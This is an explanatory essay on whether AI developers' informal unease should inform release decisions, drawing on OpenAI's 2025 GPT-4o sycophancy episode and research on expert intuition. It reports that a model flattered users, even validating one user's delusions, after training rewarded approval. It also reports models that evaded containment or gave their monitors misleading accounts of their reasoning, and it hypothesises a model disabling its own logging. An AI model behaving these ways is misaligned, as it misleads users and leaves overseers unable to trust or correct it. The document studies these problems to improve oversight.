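# Should AI developers' informal unease count as evidence in risk decisions?

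## Informal unease, formal tests and a release that went wrong

Developers and testers who work with an AI model every day sometimes sense that something is wrong with it before any test has found a fault. AI companies rely heavily on recorded test results when they decide whether to keep training a model, use it inside the company or release it to the public. The people making these decisions have to judge how much weight to give such impressions alongside the test results. In an unusually well-documented example from April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT that had done well in tests, although some testers were uneasy about it.

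OpenAI finished rolling out a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 25 April 2025. Users complained right away that it flattered them. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot answered that it had potential, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) describes a more serious case, in which a user reported having stopped taking medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT congratulated the user on speaking the truth so clearly. AI researchers use the word sycophancy for a model's tendency to seek the user's approval at the expense of being accurate or helpful.

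About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the matter. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began moving everyone back to an earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

### What the four checks showed

On 2 May, OpenAI published a fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describing four kinds of check that a new model goes through before launch.

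Offline evaluations test a model on stored sets of questions, without live users, and score its answers on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. The April update's results generally looked good, including those on behaviour. But none of OpenAI's pre-deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy, even though it was against the Model Spec, the company's document on how its models should behave.

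OpenAI's safety evaluations, which could block a launch, dealt mostly with the harm a malicious user might do with the model's help and with the model's answers in high-stakes situations, such as questions about suicide or health. The company also had tests for deception and made-up facts, but used them mainly to track progress over time. It did not publish the update's safety scores. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, whose article draws on interviews by *The New York Times* with more than 40 current and former employees, report that the update was one of a handful of candidates with the highest marks for intelligence and safety. It therefore did well on safety tests, but those tests covered dangers other than the problem that emerged after release.

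Small A/B tests give the new version to a limited number of users and compare it with the existing one on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The candidate, which staff knew as HH, stood out in these tests. Four employees told the *Times* that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily.

In what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", experienced model designers who know the Model Spec well talk with the model at length and look for anything the automated tests might have missed. Some of them reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

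OpenAI then considered whether to withhold an update with good results "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It decided to launch because the users who had tried the model liked it. A week later it wrote that this was the wrong decision and that the testers had picked up on something its other measurements had missed.

The fault came from training. In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to give a thumbs-up to answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that this signal, together with changes to memory and data freshness, had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each of these changes had looked like an improvement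 by itself.

Training had rewarded the model for pleasing users, and the A/B test measured whether users were pleased, so a model with this fault would be expected to do well on it.

### What the testers had not said

By OpenAI's account, nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on testing and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style, so managers did not overrule experts who had identified the problem. Tone and style are related to flattery, but a manager who read "slightly off" just before the launch could hardly have inferred that the model would encourage someone's delusions.

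Employees gave the *Times* a fuller account. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had reported that HH felt off. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, it felt off because it was too eager to prolong the conversation and to validate the user in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. According to the article, all this happened before the decision to launch.

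The two versions may be compatible. OpenAI concedes that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, so they could have had a channel on the subject even if nobody used the word in the test results for this update. If OpenAI's version is right, staff had a vague feeling that was informative even though they could not explain it. If the employees' version is right, the team had a name for the fault and a written rule against it and lacked only a measurement, which is easier to explain but more embarrassing for the company. Georgetown Law's July 2025 brief still listed as open questions who had approved the update, what score it had needed, and what reports from expert testers existed.

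This case is limited evidence for other reasons too. Everyone who has described the testers' reaction already knew how the release turned out. OpenAI had shipped five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and it has not said how often its testers felt uneasy about the others. If they feel uneasy about every update, their unease in April meant very little. The vibe checks may also have caught the problem in the April update but missed one in the late-March version, to which OpenAI reverted. Chief executive Sam Altman wrote afterwards that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and by Hill and Valentino-DeVries's account that included the March one. Neither they nor OpenAI mention any tester who objected to the March version before its release.

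### Unease, tacit knowledge and evidence

Informal unease is a person's sense that something is wrong with a model, which they cannot yet back with a measurement or a full argument. A formal evaluation is a test of a model with a fixed procedure and a recorded score or verdict. An A/B test is therefore a formal evaluation, although it records only what people like. A vibe check is harder to classify, because the company schedules it and picks who does it, but the result is an impression. These definitions sort judgements by their form, not by how often they are right.

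The usual argument that an impression can be worth something even when nobody can justify it goes back to the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi. In *Tacit Knowing*, Polanyi (1962) observed that we know things we cannot tell. Skills are the plainest examples, since someone who can ride a bicycle usually cannot say how they keep their balance. Polanyi thought that this was true well beyond skills, and that people attending to a whole rely on particulars they could not list. Tacit knowledge is knowledge that a person uses in judging or acting but cannot fully put into words. A designer who has read many thousands of a model's replies might in this way register that a new version agrees a little too fast, but be able to report only that it feels different.

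A developer's unease might reflect tacit knowledge, but not every feeling that people can't put into words is knowledge. Cyclists find out within seconds whether they can ride. A tester who feels that a model is off may wait months to find out whether the feeling was right, or never find out, and disliking an unfamiliar style probably feels much the same as detecting a fault. Polanyi expressed the idea of tacit knowledge in *The Tacit Dimension* as "we can know more than we can tell", and the publisher's summary of the book includes prejudgments in tacit knowledge, alongside tradition and inherited practice.

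So it is better to ask a question that does not depend on what goes on in the tester's head: is the observation more likely if the claim is true than if it is false? Skillful Reasoning's *Measuring the Strength of Evidence*, an online textbook chapter, compares pr(E|H), the probability of evidence E if hypothesis H is true, with pr(E|~H), its probability if H is false. E supports H if the first is larger, and has no bearing on H if the two are equal, however striking E may be. The ratio of the two probabilities measures how strong the evidence is. Hawthorne, in *Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, calls these probabilities likelihoods and describes the approach built on them as the most influential among philosophers and logicians who study how evidence confirms hypotheses.

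Philosophers disagree about what kind of thing evidence is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence* (2006) surveys candidates including physical objects, sense data, mental states and known propositions. Someone deciding on a release does not need to settle this, because they have only the tester's report of unease. That report is evidence of a fault if testers report unease more often about faulty models than about sound ones. This comparison applies whether or not the tester can explain the feeling, though being able to explain it may well affect how often testers report it in each case.

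The same rule applies to the tests. Good A/B results were about as likely from a flattering model as from a good one, perhaps likelier, so they were almost no help in judging whether this model flattered. The encyclopedia calls a discovery that spoils evidence in this way an undercutting defeater. It breaks the link between the evidence and the conclusion, as when someone tells you their name and you then learn that they are a habitual liar. A rebutting defeater directly supports the opposite conclusion, as when a credible second witness gives a different name. The fact that thumbs-up ratings had gone into training undercut the A/B test. A clean score on a good test for sycophancy would have rebutted the testers' unease, but there was no such score. OpenAI treated its favourable numbers as though they outweighed the testers' unease, when most of those numbers had no bearing on what was bothering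 the testers.

### Three ways for unease to count

To ask whether unease should "count" is to run together a question about belief, a question about effort and a question about power.

Unease can count as evidence that changes an estimate. A decision-maker who hears that testers are worried thinks a hidden fault is more likely than before. The change may be large or tiny, and it does not by itself require any action.

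A tester's unease can count as a reason to investigate. Someone can ask the tester for the conversations that bothered them and try to turn the feeling into something checkable. How much evidence is needed to justify investigating depends on how much work it takes and how bad the fault could be, so a small increase in the estimated chance of a fault can be enough. Scientists likewise don't have to prove a hunch before testing it. Polanyi (1966) argued in *The Logic of Tacit Inference* that no rules account for how someone finds a good idea for starting an inquiry.

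Informal unease can also count as authority to stop, so that an uneasy person or group can hold up a release or a training run even if the person in charge is unconvinced.

People can accept one of these and reject another without contradicting themselves. A release manager may agree that the testers' discomfort is real evidence and launch anyway, because the likely fault is mild and the update is easy to withdraw. A more sceptical colleague may think discomfort is very weak evidence and still follow it up every time, because reading a few transcripts takes only an afternoon. If discomfort were as common with sound models as with faulty ones, it would give no more reason to examine this model than any other, except perhaps to keep staff willing to speak up. A board could give testers a veto while expecting most vetoes to be mistaken, because it wants a counterweight to the people whose targets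 depend on the launch.

Reactions to the April update move between these positions. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2025), in a post also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, judged that the biggest mistake was letting automated evaluations and A/B tests overrule the vibe checks. That could mean that the testers' views deserved more weight, or that the testers should have made the final decision. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem*, is more explicit and makes two separate demands. First, a company must at least find out why the vibes are off before it launches. Mowshowitz compares bad vibes to Chesterton's fence, after the maxim that nobody should pull down a fence until they know why it is there. Second, if the expert testers collectively object, they should have a veto until someone persuades them otherwise. A reader can accept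 the first demand without accepting the second. OpenAI moved towards the second when it later promised to let qualitative signals block a launch.

OpenAI's own description of the decision includes only two options, to launch or to withhold, and leaves out the option of investigating first. OpenAI might have turned the testers' feeling into a score in a day or two with an existing test for sycophancy. Anthropic, the rival company that makes the Claude models, had built an evaluation for it in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, and Georgetown Law points to two public collections of test material on the subject. Somebody would have had to think of sycophancy first, though, and the two accounts disagree about whether anybody had. The case for investigating before launch still seems strong on either account, and stronger than the case for a veto. A veto would have stopped this update,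 but nobody can tell from one bad launch how many good ones it would have stopped too.

### The same question in late 2026

OpenAI could roll back the April update in about a day. The models that now worry staff are far more capable, and most of the public has never used them.

On 24 November 2026, *Scoop — AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), published by the news site Axios, reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. Its sources are more than two dozen unnamed people "familiar with the internal debates", some inside the companies and some outside. The article does not give a figure for "many" or say how many of the sources had worked with the models. People who talk to a reporter about a danger are probably more worried than colleagues who do not. Some of the sources consider the problem fixable,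 while others want the companies to stop training new models.

Neither company denied the worry in its reply. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might slow down or hold back even at a cost. The spokesperson added that Anthropic had already delayed the early training of a recent model to allow more security work.

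Less of this is unease in the sense defined above than the headline suggests. Much of what the sources describe is second-hand test results about models that were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and models that hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Public material points the same way. In September, in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (2026), Mills had reported that the two companies and outside researchers were reviewing a very large number of recorded episodes of misbehaviour, though some came from tests meant to provoke it and most had done no known harm outside the companies. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) quotes Altman on the record as saying that OpenAI's unreleased models show "various degrees of misalignment", meaning behaviour or aims that depart from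 what their developers intended. It also reports that OpenAI slowed the release of its Astra model because it could not rule out that the model had reached the "critical" level in the company's written risk policy. In late September the company held back a later version, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns, saying that it "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026).

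Another part of the worry is a prediction backed by reasoning that others can examine. One researcher told Axios that models that are really smarter than people will be able to trick them, at which point many current safeguards will stop working. The rest of the worry is closer to impression, and much of it is about management. Sources said they fear executives will put profit before safety, and several employees feel that executives have lost touch with how serious the risks are. These feelings may be well founded, but they give an outsider little evidence about what a particular model would do.

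No recorded score settles the step from "these tests went badly" to "nobody can release this safely", so only that step remains informal unease about the models. Someone inside the company who already has the test results learns from the staff's alarm only what goes beyond those results, and counting both in full would count much of the same evidence twice. Outsiders learn more from the alarm because they cannot see the results. The situation is almost the reverse of April 2025, when the test scores were good and the testers' discomfort was the only sign of trouble.

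It may not stay reversed. Evan Hubinger, who leads the stress-testing of models' alignment at Anthropic, wrote that "alignment auditing is starting to get really hard" (quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). Alignment auditing means examining a model for aims or habits that its developers did not intend. If the audits catch less, a clean result is less reassuring, and developers may be tempted to rely more on the people who know the model best. But a tester's lack of unease may not be worth much either, because a model that can give its monitors a false account of its reasoning may be just as able to make a good impression on the tester.

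## Whose unease is likely to be informed

When a model bothers some people at a company but not others, their confidence is a poor guide to whose impression is worth more. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein agreed on this in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise: A Failure to Disagree* (2009), though they had expected to disagree when they began comparing their views. Kahneman had spent much of his career running experiments in which intuitive judgement went wrong, while Klein had studied firefighters, nurses and other professionals whose quick judgements were often very good.

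### When intuition deserves trust

Kahneman and Klein both accept Herbert Simon's account of skilled intuition as "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". Something in the situation brings back a pattern from memory, and that pattern provides the answer. A nurse who senses that an infant is gravely ill is doing much the same thing as someone who notices that a friend looks tired.

If that is right, skilled intuition has two conditions. The environment must contain cues that regularly go together with whatever the person is judging, and the person must have had a chance to learn those cues through long practice with quick, unambiguous feedback. They need not be able to list the cues. They also need not be right every time, since even good poker players lose many hands. Share prices don't meet the first condition, because they already reflect any public information that would predict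 them. A firefighter in a skyscraper with unexpected damage to its heat shielding doesn't meet the second. There may well be cues, but the firefighter has never had an opportunity to learn them.

Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls environments where this happens "wicked". His example is an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. The physician checked these hunches by feeling the patients' tongues, without washing hands between patients, and so passed the disease on. The resulting cases must have seemed to the physician to confirm the hunches.

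Kahneman and Klein think people cannot tell from the inside which of their intuitions are skilled. People feel confident when their information is consistent, even if it is unreliable, so a few weak observations that agree can produce a firm conviction. Kahneman experienced this when he assessed officer candidates in the Israeli army. He still felt he knew how each candidate would turn out, even after figures from the training school showed that the assessments predicted almost nothing. Kahneman and Klein allow that weather forecasters and engineers seem to know the limits of their competence, but people in those jobs get clear feedback and suffer directly for their mistakes. Where those conditions are missing, testers deserve little extra belief for being certain, whether they think a model is dangerous or safe.

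### Firefighters and nurses

Klein's own account of how experts use intuition began with fire crew commanders, who have to decide quickly and with little information. Klein's *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* reports that in over 80% of cases, the commanders recognised a typical kind of situation and identified an action typical for it. There was evidence of them comparing options side by side in less than 12%, though Klein's team had expected them to narrow the choice to two options and weigh one against the other.

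Klein calls this a recognition-primed decision. It starts when the commander sees the fire as an instance of something familiar. *Command decisions* (Tissington, 2004) lists four things that recognition then brings to mind: which cues matter, what to expect next, which goals are plausible and what people typically do. If the fire does not behave as expected, the commander reconsiders what sort of fire it is. Otherwise the commander imagines carrying out the typical action. ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* describes this as a fast mental simulation, without an exhaustive list of pros and cons. If the imagined action works, the commander goes ahead. If it has a flaw, the commander tries to modify it, and moves on to the next action that comes to mind only if no modification works.

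A tester would feel informal unease about a model when a reply seems wrong for that model but the tester has not yet worked out how.

The best-known evidence that such a feeling can be well founded comes from neonatal intensive care. In a 1993 study that Kahneman and Klein describe, Crandall and Getchell-Reiter interviewed nurses who could detect life-threatening infections in infants before blood tests came back positive. At first the nurses could not say how they did it. By discussing particular incidents with them in detail, the researchers identified a range of cues and patterns. Some had not yet appeared in the nursing or medical literature, and a few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Later work with nurses at another hospital confirmed the findings, and the researchers turned them into a training programme.

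*A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* (Militello, 1995) describes such cues in more detail. It draws on interviews with 19 nurses at three hospitals about necrotizing enterocolitis, a bowel disease that kills 20 to 40% of the infants who get it. The early signs include a swelling belly, traces of blood in the stool and a change in colour or activity, but all of these are likely to appear at some point in an infant's stay anyway. The nurses looked for combinations. One or two early gut signs made them suspicious, and two or more along with signs of infection usually led them to call a doctor or the nurse in charge. They also compared each sign with that infant's chart. Even after the interviews, one cue was listed only as the "look of the baby".

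These interviews show that people can have good reasons they are unable to state. They are much weaker evidence of how often the nurses were right, because Militello asked first for a case in which the nurse had correctly suspected the disease, and only afterwards for false alarms and misses. A nurse will also remember an infant she saved far better than the many she worried about briefly who were fine. Measuring how often experts are right requires studies that count every case, and their results are much less favorable to experts.

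### The record against expert judgement

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of simple statistical formulas. The experts were mostly clinical psychologists, and the outcomes ranged from grades to criminal reoffending. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that the formula did at least as well as the experts in every study except one, which Meehl had first scored for the experts because of a statistical error. In the earliest study, from 1928, the sociologist Burgess just counted how many of 21 background facts were in a prisoner's favour. Across 3,000 parolees, prison psychiatrists were slightly better than this count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail,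 and they left many cases undecided.

A 2000 meta-analysis by Grove and colleagues combined 136 such comparisons in health and human behaviour. It counted a study as a tie unless one method was clearly more accurate, by roughly the difference between being right 50% and 60% of the time. The formula was more accurate in 63 studies and the experts in 8, with 65 ties. Experience and professional training made little or no difference. *The Meta-Analysis of Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), which covers 67 studies of mental health practitioners, found formulas only somewhat more accurate.

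Much of the error in expert judgement comes from inconsistency. The psychologist Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians diagnose patients from personality test profiles, and fitted an equation to each clinician's judgements. Kahneman and Klein recount that the equations nearly always beat the clinicians they were modelled on when tested on new cases. The equations added no knowledge that the clinicians lacked, but they always gave the same answer for the same profile.

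A set of test scores counts as a formula in Meehl's sense only once someone has shown that it predicts what happens after release, so the studies don't show that AI companies should ignore their testers and go by the scores. Kahneman and Klein say that a formula needs a reliable measure of the outcome, a body of similar cases, and conditions stable enough that it probably won't become obsolete. A company with a few very different releases a year has little of this. The studies do give a reason to distrust anyone who combines scores, transcripts and informal conversations into a verdict in their head, and executives do this at least as much as testers.

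Meehl's side still saw some use in impressions. One of the studies in the 1954 review used a scale of 30 ratings to predict how patients with schizophrenia would respond to electroshock therapy. Many of the ratings were themselves impressions, some as vague as whether a patient had an "anal" or an "oral" character. A fixed rule that combined the ratings was right about 85% of the patients who did not improve, while the psychiatrists' overall judgement was right about 49%. Testers' impressions might likewise be useful inputs even if the testers are poor at the final judgement.

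Meehl also made an exception for what people now call broken-leg cases. Suppose a formula gives a professor a 90% chance of going to the cinema tonight, and then the family doctor mentions that the professor has just broken a leg. Any sensible person would drop the formula, because the doctor knows a fact that has an obvious effect but is too rare for the formula's builder to have allowed for.

It is hard to tell a broken leg from a fact that merely seems important. In most of the 136 studies, the experts had all the formula's information and more, so they had plenty of chances to spot something decisive, yet they outperformed it in only eight. A developer who has watched a model switch off its own logging has found something like a broken leg and should report it whatever the scores are. Someone who only senses that something is wrong with the model cannot point to such a fact, so the exception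 does not cover them, but there is good reason to ask what they saw.

By 2012 the US Transportation Security Administration had about 3,000 behaviour detection officers at 176 airports, trained to watch passengers for signs of stress, fear or deception and send some of them for extra screening. The programme had cost about $900 million since 2007 when the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, reviewed it in *Aviation Security* (2013). The report examined four meta-analyses covering more than 400 studies and found that people who try to detect deception from behaviour do no better than chance or only slightly better, a rate GAO gives as 54%. Officers also referred passengers at very different rates across airports, and 21 of the 25 officers GAO interviewed called some of the indicators subjective.

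The TSA's parent department disagreed with this analysis, and one study did support its position: officers had found more high-risk passengers, such as people with forged documents, than random selection did. But the officers knew which passengers the random procedure had picked, and GAO judged the results inconclusive. The TSA then cut its list of indicators from 94 to 36. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2017) found valid evidence for only eight of them, and 175 of the 178 sources the agency had cited did not support the indicators they were cited for. The TSA ended the programme that year.

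This doesn't rule out that some officers could spot attackers, but it is hard to see how they could have learned to. Hardly any passengers are planning an attack, and an officer who let an attacker through might never hear about it.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

People who work with AI every day can make the same kind of mistake. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, ran a randomised trial in 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers chose 246 tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly decided which ones they could use AI for. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) reports that the developers were 19% slower with AI but thought it was speeding them up.

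Programmers see every task they finish, but they don't see how long a task done with AI would have taken without it. They can therefore use AI for a year and learn nothing about whether it saves time.

The 19% figure is out of date. In a February update, METR (2026) estimated that returning developers took 18% less time with AI and new recruits 4% less, although both uncertainty ranges include no effect. METR thinks the true gain could be much larger, because the trial missed many of the developers and tasks that AI helps most. Some developers were no longer willing to work without AI. The developers who believed in a speed-up in 2025 may well have been right about 2026, but that is little evidence that their judgement was good in 2025.

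METR remains wary of self-reports. In its May survey (METR, 2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR's own staff gave lower estimates than any other group of how much AI had raised the value of their work, and METR suspects this was because they had the earlier trial in mind. This suggests that people become more careful once they have seen how wrong such impressions can be. But the trial was about the developers' own speed, and they might be better at noticing a fault in a model than at timing themselves.

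### What developers get feedback on

A professional can be skilled at one task and bad at a closely related one. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule. For example, auditors are good with hard data such as unpaid invoices but much worse at spotting fraud. Likewise, a developer's unease about a model may be informative on some subjects and not on others, depending on what they have had a chance to learn.

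Testers' feelings are probably most reliable about conversational manner. They read replies all day, and a model that has begun to flatter or lecture people will do it repeatedly. Feedback is also fast. Users complained about the April 2025 version of GPT-4o as soon as they had it. But the feedback is less clear, because people disagree about what a good manner is, and some of it is misleading, which makes this a mildly wicked environment in Hogarth's sense. The users in OpenAI's A/B test preferred the flattering version, so a tester who learned from results like these would have come to like flattery. Unease about tone deserves most weight when it comes from people who have checked their earlier impressions against later complaints and incident reviews.

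Feedback on a model's reliability in coding is quick, and on small tasks it is very clear, because the program either runs or doesn't. Someone who has corrected a model's code for months has had thousands of chances to learn when it sounds more confident than it should. If they say a new version does this more often, they are quite likely right. They have had far fewer chances to learn whether the code will still be manageable next year, because by the time anyone finds out, several people and several models may have changed it.

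Testers get clearer feedback on some dangerous capabilities than on others. If a tester suspects that a model can break into computer systems, a colleague can set up a practice target, and they can see within hours or days whether the attack works. If the worry is that the model could help someone make a biological weapon, nobody can responsibly follow its instructions to the end. The tester has to rely on specialists' opinions of the answers, which take longer to get and are less conclusive. In both cases, one success shows that the model has the ability, but a failure may only mean that the tester asked in the wrong way. People who have spent long hours getting earlier models to do difficult things therefore have some basis for feeling that a new one can do more than it has shown, but less basis for feeling that it can't.

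Developers looking for concealed misbehaviour are in roughly the same position as the airport officers. When they catch a model in a lie, the feedback can be perfectly clear, because they can compare the logs of what it did with the transcript of what it claimed. But they learn about the deceptions they missed months later or never, so their idea of what a deceptive model is like comes from clumsy attempts. A tester who has caught many deceptions may still be missing most of them.

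Unlike airport officers, developers can put the same model in the same situation a thousand times and read whatever reasoning it writes down. They could also create the missing feedback by training some models to hide a known fault, mixing them with sound ones, and recording which testers can pick out the faulty models and how often they wrongly flag a sound one. A tester who did well would have a better claim to attention than the most senior person present, although planted faults may be easier to sense than ones that arise on their own.

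Catastrophe is the extreme case, because nobody has had practice at recognising a model that is about to cause one. The nearest evidence is the psychologist Philip Tetlock's long study of political and economic forecasting, in which highly educated experts predicted distant events no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein's explanation is that history is too complicated for anyone to learn the cues. A developer's dread of an AI disaster can't be recognition in Simon's sense, however well they know the model. The dread may still be justified, and a lack of practice at foreseeing disasters doesn't make them less likely. But the case for it has to rest on observations and arguments that other people can examine. The same applies to a feeling that things will work out.

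Some staff at Anthropic and OpenAI doubt that anybody can release the companies' strongest models safely. They are also making a forecast, and even the people closest to the models have had little to learn from in making it.

### Whether experience carries over to a new model

The nurses had a large advantage over developers because newborn babies are much the same from one year to the next. Militello was surprised to find few differences between nurses with about ten years in neonatal intensive care and nurses with about two, and suggested that two years may be enough to learn the disease. AI companies change their models every few months, so the model a tester starts on may be replaced well before they have two years of practice.

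How much of a tester's experience carries over to a new model probably depends on how much has changed. OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o were variations on one model, so what testers learned from one should mostly have held for the next. That experience is a less reliable guide to a new generation trained in a different way. Developers also train models not to show known faults, which may remove the sign of a fault without removing the fault. A tester who relied on a certain evasive phrase to detect dishonesty would then mistake the new model for an honest one.

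Developers' unease may still be informative when it responds to an anomaly, if Kahneman and Klein are right. They count the ability to recognise an abnormal situation as a mark of genuine expertise. Some physicians, for example, are good at realising that a patient fits no familiar category, and they deliberately search for the diagnosis instead of forcing one. Similarly, an experienced tester who says "this one doesn't behave like the others" could be right that the model is unusual but wrong about why.

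Every new model differs from earlier ones in many harmless ways. After a big change in training, testers will probably feel that something is odd whether or not anything is wrong, so their unease is weaker evidence of a fault than it would be after a small update. A feeling that a new model is fine is even less useful, because an experienced tester would feel the same about a sound model and one with unfamiliar kinds of faults.

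A company can learn some of this by recording its staff's hunches and how they turn out. Grove and Meehl argued that clinicians are not entitled to believe they are exceptions to the research without a record of their hits and misses. They thought a trainee or clerk could keep one alongside ordinary clinic work. An AI company could record who was uneasy about which version and why, who was not, and what was discovered later. However, Grove and Meehl had a few hundred cases in mind, and no company releases hundreds of models. Smaller questions, such as whether a new version will cheat on a certain kind of task, come up often enough to show within about a year whose hunches are reliable. The record on concealment and catastrophe would stay nearly empty for much longer.

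## How well clinicians' gut feelings predict serious illness

Medicine has records of outcomes that AI companies lack. Family doctors see many sick children, very few of whom are in danger, and hospital records usually show within days which ones were. Researchers can therefore ask doctors, nurses and parents how they feel about a patient and later count how often the feeling was right.

### The Belgian study

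*Clinicians' gut feeling about serious infections in children* (Van den Bruel, Thompson and colleagues, 2012) examined gut feelings that conflicted with a reassuring assessment, much like a tester's unease about a model with good scores. It covered 3,890 children and teenagers who had been ill for at most five days when they saw a family doctor or community paediatrician in Flanders in 2004.

At the end of each consultation, before any further tests or referral, the doctor recorded two separate judgments. The first was a clinical impression of whether the illness looked serious, based on the child's history, appearance and examination. The second was gut feeling, defined as an intuitive feeling that something was wrong even if the doctor was unsure why. Doctors recorded gut feeling as present, absent or unsure, and the researchers counted "unsure" as present. A panel that did not know these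 answers later decided which children had had a serious infection, defined as at least 24 hours in hospital with pneumonia, meningitis or another infection on a fixed list.

Of the 3,890 children, 21 had a serious illness. Doctors had a gut feeling about 13 of these 21, a sensitivity (the share of real problems that a signal catches) of 62%. They also had one about 107 of the other 3,869 children, a false alarm rate (the share of problem-free cases in which the signal appears) of 2.8%. But for 11 of the 13, the doctor had either judged the illness serious anyway or left no recorded impression, so the gut feeling may have added nothing in those cases.

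The doctors judged that 3,369 of the children were not seriously ill, but hospitals later admitted six of these children with a serious infection. The doctors had felt that something was wrong with two of the six and with 44 of the other 3,363. The feeling was therefore 25.5 times as common among the children with a serious infection as among the rest (its likelihood ratio). Acting on the feeling might have caught two of the six missed cases and raised 44 false alarms.

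That trade-off seems worthwhile if acting means taking a second look. Van den Bruel and colleagues recommend a full examination, advice from a more experienced colleague, and clear instructions to the parents about when to come back, rather than sending all such children to hospital.

The result depends on just two children, which is its weak point. If either child's doctor had had no gut feeling, the ratio of 25.5 would have been half as large. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values compatible with the data, runs from 7.9 to 82.0. The figure of 25.5 is therefore far less exact than it looks, though even a ratio of 7.9 would make gut feeling a useful warning.

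Some doctors had a gut feeling about a child but still did not refer the child. Nine of the 21 children with serious infections did not go to hospital after the first visit, and the doctor had a gut feeling about four of them. One was a one-year-old who had been ill for five hours. The doctor's working diagnosis was an asthma attack, but the child had pneumonia.

The researchers also looked at what triggered doctors' gut feelings when the clinical impression was reassuring. If parents thought the illness was unlike any the child had had before, the odds of the doctor having a gut feeling were about 27 times as high, or 36 times once the analysis included examination findings. Convulsions, weight loss, drowsiness, changed breathing and a child who did not laugh also made the feeling more likely, while a high temperature made no difference. Together, the recorded features explained only about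 a third of the variation in doctors' gut feelings.

The study may have partly caused the parents' influence, because the researchers had told the doctors that a gut feeling might come from an unusually anxious mother. But the doctors could also plausibly have been picking up on what the parents knew about their child.

Senior doctors' gut feelings were no more accurate than junior doctors', but they were less frequent, with the odds of having one falling by about 5% for each year since graduation. Van den Bruel and colleagues suspect that experienced doctors gradually learn to include the triggers for these feelings in their ordinary assessment. If so, senior doctors can explain some of the concerns that junior doctors can't yet put into words.

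### Attempts to repeat the result

Researchers had already used data from the same group of children to build a short decision tree. It flags a child if the doctor has a gut feeling that something is wrong, or if the child is short of breath, has a temperature of about 40°C or higher, or is between one and two and a half years old and has diarrhoea. Van den Bruel and Thompson report that the tree originally had 97% sensitivity and a 13% false alarm rate. Rules tend to perform better on the data used to create them, so the tree needed testing on new patients.

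Verbakel, Lemiengre and colleagues (2015), in *Validating a decision tree for serious infection*, ran that test in Flanders on 8,664 episodes of illness in children. Among the 3,147 episodes in general practice, the tree flagged all 11 serious infections, including four that doctors had missed at the first visit, but it also flagged 22% of the episodes without one. The abstract implies a false alarm rate of 16%, but the researchers reached that figure by adjusting the temperature threshold after trying the original version, so it is not a result on new patients. Even with the adjustment, 98% of the children flagged had no serious infection. The tree did worse in outpatient clinics and emergency departments, where adjusted versions still missed at least 8% of serious infections and flagged more than half of the children without one.

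This study did not test only gut feeling, because the decision tree flags any child with a very high fever, whatever the doctor feels. But Verbakel and colleagues also report that gut feeling alone had a sensitivity above 80% in general practice, which means it caught at least nine of the 11 cases.

A larger English study is much less encouraging. *What gives rise to clinician gut feeling, its influence on management decisions* (Turnbull, Lucas and colleagues, 2018) covered 8,394 children with a cough and a respiratory infection. Their doctors and nurses had a gut feeling that something was wrong in 20% of cases, compared with 3% in the Belgian study. The clinicians were more likely to prescribe antibiotics for these children and refer them to hospital. But once the researchers adjusted for other factors linked to the outcomes, the feeling did not predict which children would come back sicker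 or be admitted to hospital within 30 days.

That adjustment is a stricter test than a simple count because it measures whether the feeling adds information beyond the recorded symptoms and signs. In England, clinicians' gut feelings seem not to have added any. A release manager who already has the test results likewise needs to know whether a tester's unease adds anything to them.

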